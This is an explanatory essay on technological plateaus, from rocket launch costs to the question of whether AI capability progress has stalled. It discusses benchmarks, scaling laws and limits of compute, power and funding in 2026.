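Better curve-fitting can't supply information missing from the early data. Engineers sometimes know a ceiling from other evidence. The Carnot limit, for example, is the maximum share of heat that any engine can turn into work. Chip engineers knew that leakage would limit how far they could lower voltage because they understood how transistors work. They could not have learned this from a chart of clock speeds, which showed no sign of slowing until growth stopped.

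### Refining a design until it runs out

AI Impacts suggests several possible causes for the plateaus it identifies, but does not say which cause applies to which plateau. The possible causes include physical limits, regulation, shifts in research effort, and changes in prices. For example, when fuel is cheap, tractor makers have less reason to improve fuel efficiency.

Devendra Sahal, whose book supplied some of the data, argued that engineers organise their work around a basic design, which he called a "technological guidepost". They keep its essential features and make many small improvements. In his account, progress stops once they have the best possible version and restarts when someone introduces a new basic design. Sahal set out the idea in 1981 and returned to it in *Technological guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985). According to Sood and colleagues, he thought technologies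 mature because they reach limits of scale or become too complex.

Artificial light fits this account well. Its record intensity stayed flat from 1943 until 1960, when the laser replaced older ways of producing a bright beam. Speech recognition fits too, with neural networks as the new design.

If Sahal is right, the length of a plateau depends mostly on how far along the replacement is. Chip makers had CMOS ready for the heat problem of the early 1980s, but had nothing comparable in 2004. Forecasters who know which replacements laboratories are developing may therefore estimate a plateau's length better from that knowledge than from an average of 21 years.

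The theory is easier to apply in hindsight, because nobody can be sure that a design has reached its best version until a better design exists. Engineers who say a design can't be improved may only have run out of money or ideas. A plateau can also end without a fundamentally new design, as happened with rockets.

### The price of reaching orbit

Launch prices fell steeply in the 1960s, stopped falling for decades, and then fell steeply again. Engineers usually compare rockets by the cost per kilogram they can carry to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up. The prices below are in 2018 dollars and come from *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018), a review by a NASA engineer.

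| Rocket | First launch | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard (US) | 1957 | $894,700 |
| Delta E (US) | 1960 | $167,800 |
| Proton (Soviet Union) | 1965 | $4,100 |
| Saturn V (US) | 1967 | $5,200 |
| Space shuttle (US) | 1981 | $61,700 |
| Ariane 44 (Europe) | 1988 | $17,900 |
| Delta II (US) | 1989 | $15,300 |
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | 2010 | $2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy (SpaceX) | 2018 | $1,400 |

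These figures assume a full load, which few launches carry, and some are rough estimates. Jones, Arredondo and colleagues (2026), at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, put the Saturn V's launch cost at about $10,700 per kilogram in 2025 dollars. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

The length of the launch-cost plateau depends on the measure. Terzi and Nicoli's *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) estimates the average cost per kilogram across more than 4,400 launches, in 2024 dollars. It fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to about $20,000 by the early 1970s, rose slightly, and stayed there until the early 1990s, a plateau of about 20 years. By 2025 it had fallen to $3,868. But on Jones's list, no rocket beat the Proton's price for 45 years, until the Falcon 9. Governments may have subsidised the Soviet and Chinese prices, but even without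 them, the Saturn V's record lasted about 43 years.

#### Why prices stopped falling

The Saturn V was built to reach the Moon and last flew in 1973, soon after the Apollo programme ended. The average launch cost rose partly because the cheapest large American rocket was no longer flying.

NASA expected the space shuttle, which replaced the Saturn V, to save money because it was mostly reusable. Instead it cost about twelve times as much per kilogram as the Saturn V. Technicians had to refurbish it extensively between flights. Launch operations also needed about 11,000 people whether or not it flew, and it flew too rarely to spread those costs over many flights.

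Ordinary rockets stayed expensive for other reasons. Many descended from missiles, which engineers had designed for performance rather than low cost. Governments bought most launches, wanted very high reliability, and usually preferred their own country's rockets. Under cost-plus contracts, which were common, an agency paid a company's expenses plus a fee, so the company had little reason to cut costs.

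Weak pressure from government customers explains the whole plateau in American launch prices better than a lack of competition, which Jones considers the fundamental cause. Jones points to United Launch Alliance, the company that came to dominate American launches, but Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed it only in 2006. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) calls this a "merger-to-monopoly". The merger may have prolonged high prices, but it cannot explain why they stopped falling more than thirty years earlier.

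Launch prices stayed high for reasons other than physics. A 1996 study that Jones cites suggested that engineers could build a rocket like the Saturn V for a fifth of the cost, close to the Falcon Heavy's price. Nobody sold launches at that price for another 22 years.

#### What ended the plateau

The average launch cost began to fall again in the 1990s, as private satellite companies, which cared about price, became important customers. Terzi and Nicoli separated savings within each family of rockets from savings due to customers switching to cheaper families. Both have contributed since 1995, but switching has contributed more. During the Cold War, costs fell by 17% with each doubling of the total payload launched, compared with 44% afterwards.

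Their statistical test finds another break in 2010, when SpaceX introduced the Falcon 9 with support from NASA. NASA paid fixed prices, so SpaceX could keep what it saved. SpaceX built most parts itself, largely on one site, used nine identical engines on the first stage, and automated work that other companies did by hand. Developing the rocket cost about $443 million. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that the same work would have cost $1,383 million under a traditional contract.

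Cheaper manufacturing and a different kind of contract ended the plateau. People often credit reusable rockets, but the Falcon 9 was already cheap before SpaceX first landed its booster, the large first stage, in 2015. SpaceX first flew a booster again in 2017, and Jones wrote in 2018 that reuse had not yet cut launch costs at all. Reuse later helped costs keep falling.

Reusing a booster saves money only above a certain number of flights. Suppose a booster costs 100 to build, the rest of each launch costs 60, and the fuel needed for landing reduces the payload by 30%. Launching a full payload with a booster that is thrown away costs 160. The table shows the cost of launching the same payload with a reusable booster.

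| Flights per booster | Refurbishment costs 40 per reuse | Refurbishment costs 10 per reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 229 |
| 2 | 186 | 164 |
| 5 | 160 | 126 |
| 10 | 151 | 113 |

If refurbishment is expensive, the company doesn't break even until the fifth flight and never saves much. These numbers are invented, but they show how the shuttle could be reusable and still very expensive. In 2017 SpaceX's president said that refurbishing its first reused booster had cost "substantially less than half" the price of a new one.

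A reusable rocket needs plenty of cargo, and SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, its satellite internet service. Starlink now has more than 10,000 satellites in orbit. The payload launched worldwide grew by 4% a year from 2000 to 2019 and has grown by 31% a year since 2020. In 2025 the Falcon 9 flew more than 165 times.

Jones and colleagues estimate that a Falcon Heavy launch costs $90 million with reuse and $150 million without, or $1,400 and $2,350 per kilogram. Both per-kilogram figures assume the same payload, but carrying fuel for landing reduces the payload, so the true saving per kilogram is smaller.

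SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, is supposed to be fully reusable. Jones and colleagues put its cost at $67 to $900 per kilogram, but they rely on statements that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, made in 2022. Terzi and Nicoli, writing in July 2026 when Starship was still a prototype, expect about $1,000 per kilogram at first. They forecast an average cost of about $1,600 per kilogram by 2030 and $300 by 2040.

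Customers may not get all of those savings. According to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, SpaceX carries roughly 80% of the world's payload, and a company that dominant can keep prices well above its costs. Governments that do not want to depend on SpaceX may also go back to paying more for their own rockets.

### The cases side by side

The two plateaus caused by physics, in airliner speed and clock speed, have not ended. Speech recognition started improving again when researchers replaced the method, and launch costs began to fall when new customers and a new kind of contract changed the incentives. Even a cause that people can remove may last for decades, as in antibiotics and nuclear power.

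The table probably overstates how long plateaus usually last, because it lists famous cases and people remember long plateaus better than short ones. For plateaus that are still running, it gives only a minimum length. Some rows describe a fall in funding, construction or research efficiency, or an expected date that kept moving, rather than flat performance.

| Case | Began | Length | Main cause | What ended it |
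|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | About 1960 | 66 years so far | Drag near the speed of sound makes faster seats too expensive | Nothing yet; new supersonic aircraft are in development |
| CPU clock speed | 2004 | 22 years so far | Heat, once voltage could not fall much further | Nothing yet; designers added cores instead |
| Discovery of new antibiotic classes | 1960s to 1980, depending on the count | About 45 to 60 years so far | Soil screening kept finding known drugs, and new ones sold poorly | Nothing yet |
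| New drugs per research dollar (a decline) | 1950 | About 60 years | Better existing drugs, stricter rules and less productive research | Better genetic evidence, more drugs for rare diseases and flexible regulators |
| Construction of US reactors (adoption) | 1977 | 36 years | Weak demand and rising costs | Four reactors started in 2013, of which two were finished |
| Tokamak triple product | 1995 | At least 30 years so far | Governments took decades to build a much larger machine | Nothing yet; ITER should beat the record around 2039 |
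| Date of the first fusion plant (forecast slip) | 1970s | About 50 years so far | Too little funding, slow construction and unexpected physics | Nothing yet |
| US government funding for AI | By 1974 | Less than ten years | Missed promises and a demand for military uses | Expert systems |
| Interest in neural networks | About 1990 | About 15 years | Too few examples and slow computers | Web data, graphics processors and better training methods |
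| Speech recognition accuracy | 2001 to 2004 | 7 to 10 years | An exhausted method and perhaps less testing | Neural networks |
| Launch cost per kilogram | Early 1970s for the average, 1965 for the cheapest rocket | About 20 years for the average, 45 for the cheapest | Little pressure on suppliers to cut costs | Commercial customers, then the Falcon 9 |

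## How to tell whether AI progress has stalled

The OECD's scenario for a stall in AI progress includes a ceiling that anyone can check, on the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes and set the ceiling at twice the 2025 level, or about four hours. They noted that systems would reach it in six months if the trend continued.

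Systems passed that ceiling almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, has a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the same month as the OECD paper, has a time horizon of about 12 hours.

The starting point is a little uncertain. An annex to the OECD paper gives GPT-5's time horizon as 137 minutes in a table but 217 minutes in the text. The measurements come from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so "217" is probably a slip. METR later re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at about three hours with a larger set of tasks, so part of the rise since GPT-5 comes from the new tasks. But even twice 217 minutes is only about seven hours,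 well below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

All this shows is that the ceiling was too low. AI progress could still stall in 2027 or 2029, at a higher level.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Then an AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

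p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%. This is a logistic curve like the one used for plateaus, but it is a function of task length rather than time.

GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.83. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

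The human times come from people who are new to the task, so a two-hour horizon means work that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might finish it much faster.

### How a score can go flat while systems improve

Tests with a maximum score can no longer show progress once the best scores get close to it, as happened with BIG-Bench Hard. The best score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, has risen from 18% to 98.5%, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress.

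METR defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. The metric has no upper limit, but estimating it requires tasks that are too long for the agent, and METR's tasks have a maximum length. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its 12-hour estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

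METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at roughly 17 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of 6 October it had logged no further updates. Someone looking only at that chart would have seen no new record for five months, because METR had run out of suitable tasks.

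METR concluded in November that AI was still advancing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

One partial remedy is to require a higher success rate. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, so METR can still measure it with its existing tasks. A 99% horizon would be harder to measure, because METR would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

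### How scores can rise while usefulness does not

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* recalls that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. METR's tasks are closer to real work, but a computer has to be able to mark them, which excludes many jobs where people disagree about what a good result looks like. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no cooperation with others and rarely punish mistakes, and that the sample of human testers was small and biased. METR itself has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

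These objections matter more for the level of a time horizon than for its trend. If every reading were five times too high, a plateau would still be visible. The trend becomes misleading only if the gap between tests and real work changes.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He uses data that OpenAI released about its own research work, and finds that the length of task its AI could do with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is some of the best evidence available on practical usefulness, though it covers only one company and a few months. Task length was also still rising, so the slowdown is relative to a forecast.

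### What the measures showed at the end of 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation by combining more than fifty tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and estimates them together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.2, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, and models 10, 20 and 30 points more capable score 88%, 98% and 99.8%. An easy test therefore soon stops distinguishing between good models, but harder tests can replace it because some models have taken both.

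Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary. It fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch adds new data. Such details can affect the measured gain from one model to the next. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a competing index, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had gained 4 points on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, it put the gain at 6 points.

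| Measure | Latest figure | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, best model | 174 (November 2026) | 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | about 17 hours (April 2026) | doubles every 129 days |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | – | 3.2-fold growth in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026 |
| Use of AI agents in business | under 10% in most business functions | – |

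The revenue figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and exclude Google's Gemini. Globaia reports the figure for agents, which comes from Stanford University.

None of these measures shows a plateau. But revenue and business use reflect adoption, so even if they were flat, that would be weak evidence of a stall in capability.

AI capabilities may even be improving faster than before. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

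The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier years may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent ones look fast.

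The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. So outsiders can misjudge the trend because companies have not released their best models.

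### The scaling wall of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had disappointed some of the company's employees. It improved on GPT-4, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and was perhaps no better than existing models at programming. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of text.

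An AFP article in Hürriyet Daily News, *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, reported signs of a plateau and quoted the researcher Sasha Luccioni, who thought "bigger is better" had reached its limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied "There is no wall" on X.

Both sides had money at stake. Altman's investors were paying for continued progress, while Sutskever's new company had much less funding than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

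The claim about pre-training was at least partly right. Epoch AI finds that models without special training in reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. But developers have put more of their effort into reasoning models since then, so that figure may understate how much pre-training could still improve models.

But two months before the reports, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. In the same month as the reports, the Obsolete Newsletter's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* rightly argued that returns to larger pre-training runs seemed to be levelling off, but that o1 offered another way to make progress. The article doubted that this approach would be affordable, because each equal gain in o1's test scores required multiplying the computing power.

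The best score on the Epoch index rose from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 147 for o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup to April 2024, so the alarm about a stall came while the index was rising almost twice as fast as in earlier years.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model and cost $150 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scored higher than earlier models on a range of tests, but users of the comparison site LMArena did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, and many people reasonably asked whether the improvement was worth the price.

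GPT-5 got a similar reception that August. Besides improving in competition mathematics, it answered 86% of expert-level science questions correctly, compared with 70% for GPT-4o. Its 80% time horizon was 26 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for GPT-4o. The users' verdict was evidence of what they wanted from a chatbot, but it provided little evidence about the limits of the technology.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling. OpenAI charged the same for its output as for GPT-4o's, which suggests it was not a much larger model. This is weak evidence, since a company can cut prices to win customers, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computing power had gone into training GPT-5. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about four times as long as GPT-5's on the same set of tasks.

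### Announcements of the end of Moore's law

People have made the same mistake about computer chips. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* recounts that Gordon Moore originally predicted a doubling every year. Someone who held him to that pace could have said the prediction had failed in 1975, when he revised it, but exponential growth continued for decades at a slower rate.

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that Moore's law was dead. He mainly meant that new chips no longer gave buyers twice the performance for the same money. In 2024 Nvidia announced a processor with 208 billion transistors, nearly four times as many as its A100 of 2020 and close to Moore's pace, partly by joining two chips in one package. Huang had a point about price, as Sutskever did about pre-training, but neither showed that the wider trend had ended.

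A new report of a stall may be correct even if earlier ones were wrong. Observers can also mistake a real plateau for a short delay, as The Register did with Intel's clock speeds in 2004.

### A practical test

If AI progress has stalled, a broad index of capabilities, the length of tasks AI can complete, and its performance on real work should all stop improving. How long these measures would have to stay flat to indicate a stall depends on how noisy they are and how long past pauses lasted.

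Scores on the Epoch index typically have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which makes the margin on the difference between two models about 4 points. That is less than four months of growth at the recent pace, so a flat spring or summer is not evidence of a stall.

Even a year without a rise in the index's top score would not be enough to show that AI progress has stalled. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists GPT-4's time at the top of the index as the longest of any model. It began in March 2023 and ended no later than June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it lasted up to 15 months, and faster progress followed.

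Two years is a more reasonable threshold. At the recent pace, the index would rise 28 points in that time, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Time horizons suggest a similar threshold. At one doubling every 129 days, they grow about sevenfold in one year and fiftyfold in two. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 13 times the bottom, so that much uncertainty could hide one year of growth but not two.

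Two years without improvement would therefore be good evidence of a plateau if all of these were true:

- The best score on a broad index had risen by no more than its margin of error, and several of the tests in it still left plenty of room for improvement.
- The 80% time horizon was flat on a set of tasks that included many the agents could not do.
- AI systems were not managing longer or harder work inside companies, judged by people and not only by automatic checks.
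- Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models found no improvement there either.

The last condition matters because AI companies paused some training in 2026 and kept some of their best models to themselves. If these practices lasted longer, the public record could show no progress while the companies' internal models kept improving.

Evidence about inputs helps explain a flat result and could justify suspecting a plateau after one year instead of two. One input is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

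| Results | Training compute and research | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat everywhere | Still growing fast | The current methods are close to their limit |
| Flat everywhere | Shrinking | Developers lack money or chips, or are holding back |
| Flat in public models only | Growing | Companies are withholding their best models |
| Flat on tests, rising in real work | Either | The tests are saturated |
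| Rising on tests, flat in real work | Either | The tests reward the wrong skills |

The first row would be the strongest sign of a technical ceiling, because developers would be spending far more and getting nothing for it, much as drug companies did in the last years of soil screening.

Another useful measure is the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. For language models, that amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Hobbs and colleagues cite. If it kept falling while the best results stayed flat, researchers would still be finding better methods, and the computing power saved could go toward another attempt at a more capable model. If it also stopped falling, progress would look much less likely to resume quickly.

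AI did not meet this test at the end of 2026. The Epoch index had set a record in November, and METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this judgement and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review. If progress did stop in December 2026, the two-year test would confirm it only in December 2028, about 18 months before the OECD's scenarios end.

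## Which of these causes could slow AI

Much of AI's progress comes from growth in training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly fivefold a year, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. Progress could slow because each gain costs more, because power, chips or data run short, or because investors stop paying. Researchers could also run out of ideas, and companies or governments could hold AI back on purpose.

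### Rising cost per gain

AI developers have kept improving their models by using more compute each year, just as chip companies kept Moore's law going by paying for more research each year. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, show how steeply the compute needed rises as the error falls.

A language model predicts text one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability. Its error on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his co-workers at OpenAI reported that the average error falls with training compute C as follows:

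error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers had already increased compute enough to halve the error once, and that halving it again would take another millionfold increase.

Later researchers found that Kaplan's team had misestimated its exponents, partly because it used small models and left some parameters out of the count, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, explain. Newer scaling laws also include a floor:

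error = E + k × C^(−α)

E is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because a sentence can often continue in several equally good ways. The constant k sets the size of the rest of the error, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

| Estimate | Exponent | Applies to | Cut from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's team, 2020 | 0.05 | All error | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
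| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 0.093 | Error above the floor | 19% | 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann's team at DeepMind, 2022 | 0.154 | Error above the floor | 30% | 90 times |

The newer exponents look much more favorable, but they apply only to the part of the error above a floor, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.9. If a model's total error is 2.4, only 0.5 of it can still fall, so a 19% cut in that part lowers the total by just 4%.

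Average error is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. Whether an answer is right often depends on a few tokens, so a small cut in average error can make a model far more capable. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are decisive, and a model has a 50% chance of getting each of those ten right. It gets all ten right 0.1% of the time. If training raises the chance to 90% per token, it gets all ten right 35% of the time, but the average error over the whole answer falls by only 0.006, or about a quarter of one percent if it started at 2.4. In real training, the gains are not concentrated so precisely on the decisive tokens.

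Evidence on time horizons supports the same conclusion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method. The time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. It levelled off slightly at the top, partly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same amount of text as the smaller ones. The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew at nearly the same rate as the company's compute for research and training from 2018 to 2025.

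Rising costs therefore do not cause a plateau while compute keeps growing exponentially, but they make progress depend on that growth. The newer training for reasoning may also improve models less broadly. Hobbs and colleagues report that its gains seem to carry over to other tasks less well than gains from pre-training, and that it works best where a computer can check the answer.

### Power, chips and data

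Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that shortages of data or energy could cause a plateau before 2030. The most detailed estimate of these limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from August 2024. It gives the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030, shown here as a multiple of the compute used to train GPT-4.

| Input | Largest run by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
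|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Power across a US network of sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays inside the computer | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first input to run short. Training runs would reach that size if they grew about fourfold a year.

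The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips drawing about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But chips should be about 4 times as energy-efficient by then, less precise arithmetic should double the efficiency again, and training should last about 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of the Llama run, or roughly 6 gigawatts. In 2024 all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts.

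Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that the leading AI supercomputer of that year would need 9 gigawatts, contain 2 million chips and cost $200 billion.

The effect of limited data is harder to judge. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, and images, video and audio might triple the usable total. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which natural text runs out between about 2027 and 2029. Much depends on how well models learn from repeated text and from data that other models produce.

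Only the limit in the last row of the table resembles the heat limit that stopped clock speeds from rising. A model's layers have to run one after another, and processing more text in parallel eventually stops helping. This limit is also the furthest away. Power and chips are more like the larger machine that fusion researchers needed to beat the tokamak record, because engineers know how to supply them but need time and money. Epoch AI thought developers could greatly expand the power supply within three to five years of deciding to pay for it.

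Computing capacity was already short in 2026. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve AI models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about tenfold. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered data-centre capacity late.

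But the supply of computing power has kept growing fast. The amount that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their compute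 can grow only as fast as the world's. On this evidence, shortages of power and chips are more likely to slow AI around the end of the decade than to stop it.

### Money

The AI winters began when funders lost patience, and investors could do the same. The effect depends on how much of the growth in compute comes from spending. If compute multiplies by g each year, the wait for ten times as much is:

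years = ln 10 / ln g

| What is growing | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 4 times | 1.7 |
| New AI computing power worldwide, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 |
| What a fixed budget buys, from cheaper hardware alone | 1.3 times | 8.8 |

If budgets stopped growing, a developer would therefore wait almost nine years for an increase that now takes less than a year and a half. Growth in the world's total stock of chips would slow more gradually, because companies would keep adding new chips to the old ones. If the stock had tripled in the year before the freeze, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, it would take between five and six years to grow tenfold, ignoring chips that wear out.

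Spending was still rising steeply in late 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). They planned $720–740 billion for the year. Google's parent, Alphabet, expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, 2026).

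Customers are paying for part of AI companies' spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the autumn, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

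But the companies building the data centres are running short of spare cash. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ* cites Financial Times figures on free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. The combined total for Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. The four big builders lost nearly $900 billion in market value after they published their results, though weak holiday forecasts at Amazon and slower growth in Google's search business also worried investors.

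They are borrowing to fill the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that they and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027 and end the year $163 billion short of cash. Oracle expects its spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

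Even enthusiastic investors would struggle to keep funding growth at the present pace. Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's chips, Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth in their compute would require total investment to more than double every year. If investment doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had already started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

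Rapid revenue growth is good evidence against the idea that investors will pull out in the next few months, but much weaker evidence that spending can keep doubling until 2030. Of the causes considered here, limited funding looks the most likely to slow AI this decade.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Toby Ord writes that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". Part of his reasoning concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers had been using much less compute for this than for pre-training, so they could increase it about tenfold, and then perhaps tenfold again, without an unprecedented training budget. Further increases would require a larger total budget. The lack of a slowdown in 2026 fits his forecast but does not test whether one will come in 2027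 or later.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that better algorithms make the same compute about 3 times as effective each year, while hardware improves by a factor of 1.4. Together they give a 4.2-fold yearly gain, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of the economy stops rising. That is still fast, but about half the earlier pace, when compute grew fivefold a year and the combined gain was about 15-fold, or tenfold in about ten months. The reply is right only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute grows more slowly.

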